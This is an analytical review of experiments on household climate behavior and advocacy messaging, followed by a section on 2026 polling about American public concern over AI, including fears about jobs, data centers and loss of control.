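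Publication bias may be only part of the reason. Large trials often mail something to people who never asked for it, while small ones often work face to face with volunteers, whose behavior is presumably easier to change. A government that plans to write to every household should expect an effect near 0.03, but a local group that visits people who have already signed up might reasonably hope for a larger one.

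The estimates are closer than they look when converted to numbers of people. Van der Linden and Goldberg assume that 20% of people would act without a program. On that assumption, a program has to reach about 38 people to get one more to act if its effect is 0.09, or about 16 if its effect is 0.20. That is an extra 2.6 or 6.3 people per hundred, almost the same range as the 2% to 7% from Bergquist and colleagues.

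Nisa and colleagues also convert their average effect into a "probability of benefit" of 6.6%, which others have repeated. They got this number by dividing d by √2, which is only the first step in calculating that probability. The full calculation gives a 52.6% chance that a random person in the treated group does better than a random person in the control group, compared with 50% if the treatment does nothing.

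### Which interventions and which acts

Nisa and colleagues also sorted the trials by the technique researchers used. The "engagement" category covers goals, if-then plans and similar techniques. It includes commitments, such as a signed pledge, but these also have their own row.

| Intervention | Estimates | People or households | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 10 | 1,446 | 0.48 |
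| Nudges, such as defaults or moving recycling bins | 11 | 795 | 0.35 |
| Appeals to values | 10 | 5,952 | 0.27 |
| Engagement | 38 | 10,486 | 0.25 |
| Comparison with other people | 32 | 719,756 | 0.08 |
| Information | 53 | 2,354,243 | 0.05 |

The four techniques at the top were tested in small trials and the two at the bottom mostly in very large ones, so the order may partly reflect trial size and is not a reliable ranking of how well the techniques work. Nisa and colleagues name nudges and social comparison as the most promising, despite the low average effect for social comparison.

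The nudges in the table also leave out the most impressive one, the renewable electricity default that Ebeling and Lotz tested. Their randomized trial came out in 2015, but Nisa and colleagues found no randomized trials on renewable electricity, even though they covered papers up to 2017. On this evidence, defaults should rank first wherever somebody can set one. Comparison with neighbors has a small effect but very good evidence behind it. Commitments and if-then plans could be better than comparison, but they still need large trials on climate behavior. Information ranks last, although researchers have tested it more than anything else.

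The size of the effect depends at least as much on the behavior targeted as on the technique used. The average effect was largest for recycling, at 0.46, which fits both the low-cost hypothesis and the Campbell paradigm. It was 0.09 for energy use and 0.04 for driving and for buying efficient appliances. The averages for eating less meat (0.24) and wasting less food (0.23) were higher, but they come from fewer than 900 people altogether, and neither is clearly different from zero. Nisa and colleagues found no trials on flying.

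Stern (2020) argued in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action to limit climate change* that testing these techniques alone underestimates them, because they can achieve much more when combined with measures that remove practical barriers. On this view, a leaflet about insulation may only help households that can also get a grant and a reliable builder. Stern also argued that researchers should concentrate on acts that save a lot of carbon.

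Stern also thought the trials had focused too much on frequent acts and too little on important one-time decisions, such as buying a car. Nisa's team answered in *Reply to 'A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action'* that one-time decisions don't always have a larger effect. By one estimate, eating fewer animal products cuts a person's footprint by 22%, while buying a fuel-efficient car cuts it by 9%. They also pointed out that interventions had hardly affected one such decision, buying an efficient appliance. Neither argument answers Stern's point about combinations, because Nisa's team had deliberately looked at behavioral measures in isolation.

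Nisa and colleagues found no evidence that effects lasted after an intervention ended, but only 15 studies had checked, and the plausible range was wide enough to include a moderate lasting benefit. Duration may also help explain the apparent conflict with the Opower results, since half of the interventions had lasted a week or less, while Opower's households had been getting letters for two years.

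### The tournament in 63 countries

Rankings like this compare trials that used different people, acts and measurements. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, avoided this problem by testing 11 interventions at once on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They chose the 11 from 36 ideas that researchers had sent in, and each intervention took about five minutes or less. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

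| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making it feel closer to home | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information online | Gloomy messages about the consequences | 12.1% |
| Pages of a tree-planting task (0 to 8) | None | None |

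The last task was meant to take effort. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for every page they finished. None of the 11 interventions got people to finish more pages than the control group, and several, including all three winners in the table, got them to finish fewer.

People who supported climate policies more strongly planted more trees, whichever intervention they had received. But the letter to a future child increased support and reduced planting, so the correlation alone could have led someone to predict wrongly that the letter would increase planting.

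The time the interventions took may explain some of this. Those that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who answer online surveys may be willing to spend only a limited time on them. After adjusting for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that five of the other interventions increased planting. This is much weaker evidence than the main result, because they hadn't planned the analysis in advance and didn't randomly assign how long people spent on the interventions.

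The task also left little room for improvement, because 53% of the control group finished all eight pages and could not have done more. The tournament is therefore better evidence that changing opinions doesn't reliably change behavior than that nothing can increase effort. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) reports that making climate change feel closer increased people's motivation to exert effort, though it had reduced tree planting in the tournament.

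In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as "nothing will work".

### Whether nudges weaken support for policy

Even an effective nudge could do harm if it made people less willing to accept stronger measures. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. People were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a green energy default. The researchers thought the default gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When participants learned how little the default would achieve, offering it no longer reduced their support for the tax.

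Chater and Loewenstein later distinguished an individual frame, which tries to help people behave better within the existing system, from a system frame, which tries to change the rules. They think behavioral scientists, themselves included, have put too much effort into the individual frame, and that companies opposed to regulation have encouraged it. The oil company BP, for example, promoted the idea that people should calculate their own carbon footprints.

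Some of the evidence in this section supports them. Trials on driving have produced almost nothing, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that governments may need to prioritize top-down change. But taxes have less of an advantage in the short run, when Opower's letters cut electricity use as much as a price rise that voters would probably have resented. A carbon tax would do far more over time because it also affects what power companies burn and what manufacturers sell. It would have to pass first, though, and voters in Washington State rejected one twice.

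Green defaults are hard to classify as either individual or system change. A supplier or regulator changes the rules, and a household gets different electricity without deciding anything. Stern's argument for combining measures also implies that governments can both change the system and help people respond to it.

Thinking about personal behavior also probably does not usually weaken support for policy. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found that it rarely did, and that it sometimes strengthened support. In the 63-country tournament, none of the interventions reduced average support for climate policies, although gloomy messages reduced it among people who doubted climate change. But the tournament tested messages, so it does not show whether nudges that seem to offer a painless alternative to policy would reduce support.

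Hagmann and colleagues asked people to consider a green electricity default and a carbon tax side by side, but most people encounter them separately. Customers whose supplier has switched them to green electricity may barely remember the change, so they may not feel that the problem is being dealt with. A more realistic test would follow such customers and see how they later voted on a carbon tax.

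## Experiments on climate advocacy: letters, donations and protest

Few experiments have tried to get people to write to politicians, donate to campaigns or attend protests, and many of those only asked people what they intended to do. The largest that also recorded some real actions is *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026). A megastudy tests many treatments at once on the same outcomes, as the 63-country tournament did.

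### What the megastudy measured

Behavioral scientists and campaigners submitted 60 ideas for messages. A panel of experts ranked 31 of them without knowing who had submitted them, and Goldwert and colleagues tested 16. They added a seventeenth, writing a letter to a child to read in the future, because it had increased support for climate policy in the 63-country tournament. They randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of the 17 messages, each of which took about five minutes, or to a control group that watched a video on tying knots. The invitation to the study didn't mention climate change.

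Participants then had the chance to take various climate actions, presented in random order. The table shows how many people in the control group took each action or said they would.

| Act | Kind of evidence | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Move money out of a bank that funds fossil fuels | Commitment | 73% |
| Support candidates who would act on climate change | Commitment | 68% |
| Attend a climate march | Commitment | 65% |
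| Start a conversation about climate change | Commitment | 65% |
| Subscribe to a climate group's newsletter | Self-report | 22% |
| Sign a petition | Self-report | 19% |
| Share a climate video on social media | Stated willingness | 16% |
| Donate from a $10 bonus | Real for 100 people | 49% |
| Write to a representative | Real and delivered | 41% |

The commitments are hard to believe, because three times as many people committed to a march as said they had subscribed to a newsletter, which takes a few seconds. They could have subscribed immediately, whereas committing to the march required nothing of them until later.

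Participants divided $10 between themselves and an environmental organization, but the researchers carried out the choices of only 100 people, drawn at random from more than 31,000. Giving away the whole $10 therefore cost a participant about three cents on average.

The letter is the best measure of political action in the study. Participants typed it into a box, and the researchers forwarded it to a local representative. In the George Mason surveys, only 8% of Americans said they had contacted an official about global warming in the past year, often because nobody had asked them to. Here somebody asked, supplied the box and found the address, and 41% wrote. These were paid participants in the middle of a survey, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that small obstacles stop many people from writing. (Not all of them were worried about the climate. The researchers counted any clear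 opinion, including dismissive ones, and about a third of the control group wrote in favor of climate action.)

### Which messages worked

Goldwert and colleagues converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers into three scores: public advocacy (the newsletter, video, conversation and march), political advocacy (the petition, letter and candidates) and financial advocacy (the donation and the bank). A gain of 10 percentage points on one of these scores doesn't mean that 10% more people acted. For example, someone who rates their commitment to marching at 60 out of 100 instead of 40 raises the public advocacy score even if they never march.

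The table gives the gains over the control group, in percentage points, for seven of the messages.

| Message | Public | Political | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Keeping American nature pure and sacred | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| What climate change costs households | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Protecting nature as a patriotic act | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Letter to a future child | 3 | 1 | 6 |
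| Jobs, health and other side benefits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Americans' shared guilt for emissions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two messages had no detectable effect on any of the scores, although campaigners often use them.

The most effective message overall was a short quiz about whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching help to fight climate change. Participants who doubted that sharing a video helps were told "Wrong!" and given reasons. Participants also read that the Sunrise Movement, an American climate campaign, had helped get climate policies into law, and that taking action would make them happier. They were asked to remember or imagine making a friend through taking action.

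The researchers offered participants the same four kinds of action that the quiz had recommended a few minutes earlier. Unlike the knot-tying video, the quiz could have revealed which answers the researchers wanted, so some of the 10 points may come from people who had worked this out.

In follow-up experiments, the message worked better when it combined efficacy and emotional benefits than when it used either alone. A further analysis attributed most of the effect to a stronger belief that climate action works. But the researchers measured that belief after participants had decided whether to act, so agreeing to act may have strengthened the belief.

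The message about purity raised real donations the most, by about 70 cents out of the $10. Participants were shown the polluted air of the Great Smoky Mountains and burning trees in Sequoia National Park, and asked how sinful it would be to lose such places.

Participants were 8.8 percentage points less likely to act on a request when it came on the eighth page than when it came on the first, a difference almost as large as the effect of the best message. The drop was steeper for donating and for writing the letter. A campaign that wants letters should probably ask for them first.

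### People who left early

The figure of 31,324 includes everyone who began the study. Completion counts in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *Supplementary Materials* total 25,808 people who finished their message or video and 21,256 who finished all the tasks. The tasks were finished by 73% of those who took the quiz on collective efficacy, compared with 61% of the control group.

The patriotic message raised the odds of writing to a representative the most, by 27%, or by 26% for letters in favor of climate action. But the margin of error for the control group fits a sample of about 1,740 people, which is everyone who began. This suggests that people who quit before reaching the letter were counted as having chosen not to write one.

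The next table recalculates the share who wrote in favor of climate action, using only people who got as far as the tasks.

| Group | Began | Reached the tasks | Wrote, of all who began | Wrote, of those who reached the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,739 | 1,383 | 34% | 42% |
| Patriotism | 1,743 | 1,529 | 39% | 44% |
| Collective efficacy | 1,742 | 1,537 | 38% | 43% |
| Purity | 1,737 | 1,507 | 37% | 43% |
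| Letter to a future child | 1,733 | 1,194 | 30% | 44% |

On this count, the patriotic message's lead over the control group shrinks from about 5 percentage points to 2, which could easily be chance. The recalculation may understate the effect, because a message that keeps lukewarm people in the survey lowers its own average. Still, much of the apparent effect on letters may have arisen because the messages kept more people in the survey than a knot-tying video did.

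The results for the broader scores are more robust. When the researchers controlled for party, age and other characteristics, which limited the analysis to people who had finished the survey, the quiz still raised public advocacy by 7 points, political advocacy by 3 and financial advocacy by 6. Their own checks for uneven dropout also supported the effects of the quiz, the purity message and the message about household costs, but some other messages no longer had a clear effect.

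### Democrats and Republicans

Many of the messages were effective among Democrats. The quiz raised public advocacy by 9 points and political advocacy by 4, the largest increases on those two scores. The letter to a future child raised financial advocacy by 7 points.

Most messages had little effect on Republicans. The largest gain was 7 points in financial advocacy, from the message about purity, which its designers wrote to appeal to both liberals and conservatives. Earlier research had found that American conservatives care more than liberals about purity and sanctity. However, each group had only about 360 Republicans, and with groups that small, the largest of 17 results is usually partly due to chance.

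### Sinclair's contest and the dispute about intentions

In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest among 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change. They compared 17 treatments with a control group that went straight to the questions. Participants said whether they intended to do 12 things more or less often. Seven were individual acts, such as eating vegan meals, and five were collective ones, such as volunteering or contacting a representative.

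Six of the treatments strengthened intentions, and all six had people think about the future. In the most effective one, participants imagined themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. The letter to a future child was second, by a small margin. Making a detailed plan for one act also worked, as did listing its personal benefits.

Learning about carbon footprints, or about how much carbon various acts save, convinced people that those acts would have more impact if many people did them, but it didn't make them intend to do more. Imagining a bad future strengthened people's intentions without changing their beliefs about impact. Theories that give efficacy a central role don't easily explain either result.

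Dablander and colleagues objected that the study's title referred to action, although the study measured only intentions. More seriously, they argued that the message that most increases intentions may not be the one that most increases behavior, because ticking a box takes a moment and going to a protest takes an afternoon. They said nobody had shown that messages with larger effects on intentions also have larger effects on behavior.

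Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Reply to Dablander et al* that they hadn't measured behavior, but cited evidence that treatments with larger effects on intentions tend to have larger effects on behavior. They had chosen acts because people found them feasible, whereas protest and civil disobedience carry risks of injury or prosecution. Measuring all 12 acts directly for thousands of people would have cost too much, so they saw their contest as a way to choose which messages to test in an expensive trial.

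A contest on intentions is a reasonable first stage, provided it doesn't throw out messages that would have worked. The evidence for a link between intentions and behavior comes partly from Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, in which behavior changed only about half as much as intentions did. Such a contest can probably identify some hopeless messages, but it is a poor way to choose between two good ones. Sinclair and colleagues let participants click through to real petitions, but a programming error lost part of the data, so they did not report this behavior.

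Loh and Ren worried that messages tested on people who believe in climate change might backfire among those who deny it. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) added back the participants they had excluded and found no sign of backfiring, although very few of those participants were deniers.

### Following students into activism

Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action*, tracked attendance at climate events. They recruited students at the University of California, San Diego, who believed in climate change but had little or no history of activism. For six weeks the students received bulletins listing events held by two local climate groups. For the next six weeks they also watched two 20-minute videos a week, based on a course that had repeatedly moved students to climate action. A member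 of the research team attended the groups' events, which took place on Zoom because of the pandemic, and checked the names on screen against the list of participants.

The videos seemed to raise students' belief in collective efficacy by half a standard deviation and their confidence in their own abilities by almost as much. The researchers had expected about 30% of the students to attend at least one event, but only two of the 96 who completed the study attended any while the videos were running. One went to five events and the other to one.

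The study had no control group, so something other than the videos could have strengthened the students' belief that climate action could succeed. This hardly affects the main result, because attendance was close to zero. Dablander and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a gap between intentions and action, but Sinclair and colleagues point out that the videos hadn't strengthened the students' intentions to take part either.

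In interviews with 40 of the students, 75% blamed Zoom fatigue for staying away, 62% the lack of normal socializing and 57% their coursework. Only 10% said they weren't sure they could make a difference, which was the doubt the videos had mostly addressed.

The researchers then tried a small version in person. Students watched the videos together, met an activist every week and could go to events on campus. Two of the 38 students went to an event, once each. In the final discussion, students most often mentioned lack of time, clashes with other commitments and not being paid to attend. The researchers concluded that the payment for joining the study, $100 the first time and $150 the second, had attracted students who were short of time and money.

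A more demanding course had better results. In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) gave students in the Netherlands six three-hour classes in which they met climate organizers and planned campaigns. Students also joined a social media channel that advertised local events. They recorded their actions daily for two weeks before the course, two weeks after it and two weeks three months later. Just after the course, they reported more civic participation (such as signing petitions), formal lobbying of politicians and grassroots activism than a control group.

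This is encouraging but weak evidence. The students weren't randomly assigned, they reported their own behavior, and the before-and-after comparison included only 30 of them and 21 controls. The researchers excluded 29 people who had come to fewer than three of the six classes, so those who remained were probably the keenest. The increase in all collective acts combined wasn't statistically significant.

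### Misjudging what other people think

People may also hold back because they think few others care. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If Ruth believes that hardly anyone else at the hospital worries about the climate, she may keep quiet, and her colleagues may then assume that she isn't worried.

The best-known evidence is *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. *Americans experience a false social reality* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that Americans also underestimated support for major climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported them, but the average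 guess was between 37% and 43%.

The 69% figure is only what people said in a survey. If far fewer would actually pay, those who guessed 43% may have understood their neighbors quite well. The error about policy is harder to explain this way, because both the question and the guess are about opinions.

Correcting the error can increase donations. *Misperceived social norms and willingness to act against climate change* reports an American experiment in which Andre and colleagues told some participants how many Americans try to fight global warming, or how many think people should. Participants then divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of the choices. Those who were told the figures gave somewhat more, and the effect was strongest among climate change skeptics.

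Sinclair and colleagues had less success when they gave participants national poll results on climate attitudes, either as a quiz or as plain text. Neither version strengthened intentions to act or share information. All their participants believed in climate change, which may explain the difference if corrections mainly influence skeptics. In the megastudy, the successful quiz also told people that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, while many assume that only 60% do. This was one sentence among many, so its contribution can't be isolated.

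Goldwert and colleagues cite research showing that American officials also underestimate their constituents' support for clean energy, partly because conservatives and interest groups contact them more often. Letters from worried constituents could help correct this misperception even if they contain no new arguments.

### Persistence, policy and the choice of message

Two weeks after the megastudy, the researchers invited participants back, and 8,161 completed a second survey. None of the messages had a detectable effect by then. With around 450 people per group, the survey was too small to detect a small lasting effect. But it should have detected the quiz's original effect on public advocacy (d = 0.30) if that effect had fully lasted, so it had probably faded at least partly. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the people who came back were younger on average.

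The Dutch students' activism had also faded after three months, although the follow-up took place during the summer holidays. Their belief in collective efficacy was still higher than before the course, which suggests that this belief alone is not enough to keep people active.

None of these studies tracked what happened to the letters after they reached the representative's office. Goldwert and colleagues mention that more than a quarter of fossil fuel projects that met with public resistance were canceled, suspended or delayed. But some projects fail without any opposition, and a campaign against one pipeline is very different from a few hundred letters written during a survey.

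All three contests included the letter to a future child, which allows one small test of whether the best message for intentions is also the best for action. The letter increased policy support the most in Vlasceanu and colleagues' study and intentions the second most in Sinclair and colleagues' study. In the megastudy, it also raised financial advocacy, which includes real donations. But it reduced tree planting in the 63-country tournament, and it didn't get more people to write to their representatives.

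## What surveys show about concern over AI and its political weight

Most Americans are wary of AI, and they have become warier since 2021. But hardly any name it when pollsters ask what the country's biggest problem is.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, all based on random samples. In every one, people with a negative view of AI outnumbered people with a positive view, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited, and also offered a middle answer. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. Much of the difference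 between 9% and 34% is probably due to Pew's middle answer, which mildly hopeful people could choose instead.

When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one. Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

### Jobs, children, data centers and catastrophe

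A general question about AI combines several worries, some of which the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures separately. The center surveyed about 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and about 1,320, mostly the same people, in June and July. It asked what type of impact they expected AI to have over the next 10 years on 13 things, including jobs and children's safety online.

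The best recent source on public concern about AI catastrophe is the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

In the next table, the figures on people's own jobs come from the center's first survey, the figures on survival come from Quinnipiac, and the rest come from the center's second survey.

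| Worry | What the pollsters asked | Worried or negative | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in general | AI's impact on employment and jobs | 58% | 32% "very negative" |
| One's own job | How worried workers are about losing their job or hours to AI | 41% | About 14% "very worried" |
| Children | AI's impact on children's safety online | 61% | 40% "very negative" |
| Data centers | Whether people would oppose or support new ones in their area | 61% | 44% "strongly oppose" |
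| Human survival | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten it | 73% | 38% "very concerned" |

Survival seems to be the most widespread worry, but the totals aren't comparable because the polls offered different answers. The Annenberg center let people say that good and bad effects would be equal, and 23% said so about jobs, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to call themselves concerned or not concerned. If one counts only the strongest answers, worry about survival ranks between worries about jobs and children.

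People can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen even if they think it unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% could reasonably give that answer, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Quinnipiac also asked which worries people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

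A question about superintelligent AI produced a somewhat lower figure. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

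People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Some presumably expect AI to replace other people. The 41% also counts only people with jobs, because 30% of the sample wasn't working.

Opposition to data centers seems to be largely separate from worry about AI. It rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Among heavy users of AI, 29% expect it to have a negative impact, compared with 54% of people who never use it, but the two groups oppose local data centers at similar rates (60% and 64%). Campaigners who count every opponent of a data center as someone worried about AI catastrophe will overestimate how many people have that worry.

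### How the question changes the answer

In September 2026, 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll, which asks about the country's problems without giving people a list to choose from. The same share named the environment, pollution or climate change. Poor government came first with 30%, and 13% named inflation or the cost of living. People could give more than one answer, so all the responses add up to 133%.

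Gallup's results have no separate category for AI. Someone who answers "AI is taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment, and someone angry about a data center under energy. But only 1% named unemployment and fewer than 1% named energy, so these categories can't include many people worried about AI.

In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported a very different result. The British research firm Public First had polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers.

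Both results can be true. Suppose Ruth now ranks hospital waiting times first, rents second and AI third. She says waiting times, and perhaps rents, when asked to name the country's biggest problem, but includes AI when asked to pick her top concerns from a list. If a third of the population were like Ruth, AI could score near zero on the first question and a third on the second without anyone lying or changing their mind.

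Other differences between the two polls also make AI more prominent in Public First's results. Public First gave people a list, which reminds them of things they would not have thought of. It also asked about the next five years, when people may expect AI to matter more, while Gallup asks about today. The polls covered different countries too, but this probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Americans and Canadians had the most negative views of AI's effect on society of all 15 publics.

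Pollsters have asked Americans about climate change in many formats, which makes it a useful check. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), likely voters chose the one issue that would matter most to their vote. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, people chose three from a longer list. Researchers at Yale and George Mason University asked registered voters how important global warming is to their vote, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* (2026). In Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026*, adults selected every issue they consider when voting.

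| Task | Date | Climate's share |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, without a list | September 2026 | 1% |
| Choose the most important of eight issues | February 2026 | 2% |
| Choose the three most serious issues from a list | 2026 | 14.5% |
| Rate how important global warming is to one's vote | Fall 2025 | 35% "very important" |
| Select every issue one considers when voting | September 2025 | 44% |

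Climate change looks about 44 times as important in the last row as in the first. Concern about it can't have changed that much in a year, so most of the difference must come from the questions. The gap between AI's 1% and the one-third it gets in Public First's poll is no larger than the gap for climate change.

A survey can also hide concern about an issue by leaving it off the list. The eight options in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) included energy policy and climate change but not AI, so a voter who cared only about AI could not choose it.

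In June 2025, an earlier survey by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that other polls also found.

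Trippenbach and colleagues think people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life harder and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. If so, any survey question that has people rank AI against unemployment or mental health will understate how much AI matters to them, because some of their worry about those problems is worry about AI.

### AI and climate as voting issues

The 35% who called global warming "very important" to their vote were mostly Democrats. The figure was 65% among liberal Democrats, up 12 points since 2014, and 4% among conservative Republicans, down 4 points. Because of these opposite shifts, the national figure rose by only 3 points. Most voters who care about climate change would probably vote for the same party anyway, which limits how much their concern can change an election.

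Voters can also call an issue "very important" without putting it first when they choose a candidate. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, report a Pew survey from around the start of October in which 84% of registered voters called the economy very important, 73% the future of democracy and 68% healthcare. Education, immigration and foreign policy each got between 57% and 62%. These figures add up to 403%, so the average voter called about four of the six issues very important.

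Voters are less divided by party over AI than over climate. In the Pew survey that Roser cites, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is wider on some other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September. Even this gap is much smaller than the one on global warming.

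But many Americans side with neither party on AI. In July, 51% of American adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of the 12 policy areas in the survey (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit, and environment and climate policy was at 24%. In a late-September AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI (summarized in Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

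A voter who cares more about AI than any other issue would still have to choose between candidates on some other issue if both had the same AI policy, or none. A survey of what decided that person's vote would then show that AI had no weight. Climate voters don't have this problem, because the two main US parties want very different climate policies.

In the same July survey, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic answers made up 29% of responses. Pew's summary lists every answer that reached 4%, and AI isn't among them. This is evidence that a lack of choice between the parties isn't the whole explanation, since voters who wanted the candidates to take a position on AI could have said so here.

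On election day in November, about four in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). At most about three in 10 named any other issue.

Data centers had more political weight. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building them nearby, while 8% liked such officials. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

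Congressional staff don't seem to have expected this. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), published in May, only 6% of senior staffers put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters. The staffers had to choose three issues, while a voter can call any number of issues a major factor, so the staffers may have been less wrong than they look. Unlike the possible loss of control over AI, a data center has a location, neighbors and a local official who can refuse it. The same is true of the wind farm that van Zomeren and colleagues used to explain protest.

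### Real concern crowded out, or weak opinions

Concern about AI may be sincere but crowded out by nearer problems, such as the price of food, or it may be a weak opinion that many people form only when a pollster asks.

The best argument that the concern is sincere is that the answers are consistent. Roser's five surveys used different questions, and all found more negative views than positive ones. The share expecting more harm than good barely moved between Quinnipiac's polls in March and September, from 55% to 53%, although warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news shortly before the second. One would also expect a sincere worry about the future to rank low in a year when people are unhappy about prices and the government. Climate change gets 1% in Gallup's question too, and few people would conclude from that that concern about the climate is insincere.

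The best argument for weak opinions is that concern appears mainly when the question supplies it. Quinnipiac's pollsters mentioned human survival before asking people whether they were concerned about it, and saying yes took no effort. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after well-publicized warnings from experts. The 51% who agree with neither party may include many who have no idea what either party's policy is. And the people who know least about AI are among the most negative. Of those who never use it, 47% had heard little or nothing about it, and 54% expected it to be bad for the country. (This could also work the other way, if people avoid AI because they dislike it.)

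Three kinds of data could help decide between the two readings: whether people give the same answer months later, what they would give up to reduce the risk, and whether they mention it unprompted.

The Annenberg center interviewed the same 1,241 people in two surveys about four months apart. Their answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys, and their answers about how often they use AI had a correlation of 0.66.

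If everyone had invented an opinion on the spot, the correlation would have been close to zero. If instead some people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered at random, with the same spread of answers in both groups, the correlation would equal the share of people with a fixed opinion. A correlation of 0.64 would then mean that nearly two-thirds have one. Most people's answers are probably part opinion and part chance, but either way the answers are too consistent for the question alone to have produced them.

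This is good evidence that most people have some general attitude to AI, but not that they have thought about catastrophe, which the center didn't ask about. The figure also leaves out the 12% who were unsure or gave no answer in at least one survey, and people who are pessimistic about everything will give the same pessimistic answer twice. Quinnipiac asked about human survival shortly after alarming news, so concern may have been unusually high, as opposition to nuclear power was in Switzerland after Chernobyl.

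The evidence that people would make sacrifices for AI safety is weaker than it looks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But in AP-NORC's poll that month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and for people with that view slower development is a benefit. A real test would ask people to give up something they want, such as medical progress. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 57% expected AI to be good for medical research. If most people still supported the standards when told that new treatments might be delayed by five years as a result, it would be hard to call their concern an artifact of the question.

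Asking voters to choose between two hypothetical candidates would measure this better. Researchers could randomly vary each candidate's positions on AI, taxes, healthcare and immigration, then calculate how large a tax rise voters would accept to get the AI policy they prefer. The method would also work even though real parties offer voters little choice on AI.

Gallup's 1% shows that few people mention AI unprompted, but it can't separate the two readings. It measures which problem people put first, and under either reading that wouldn't be AI. It would be more informative to ask people, without giving them a list, what worries them about the next 20 years, or to ask what worries them about AI without mentioning survival. Public First's poll suggests a possible answer to the second question, because many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

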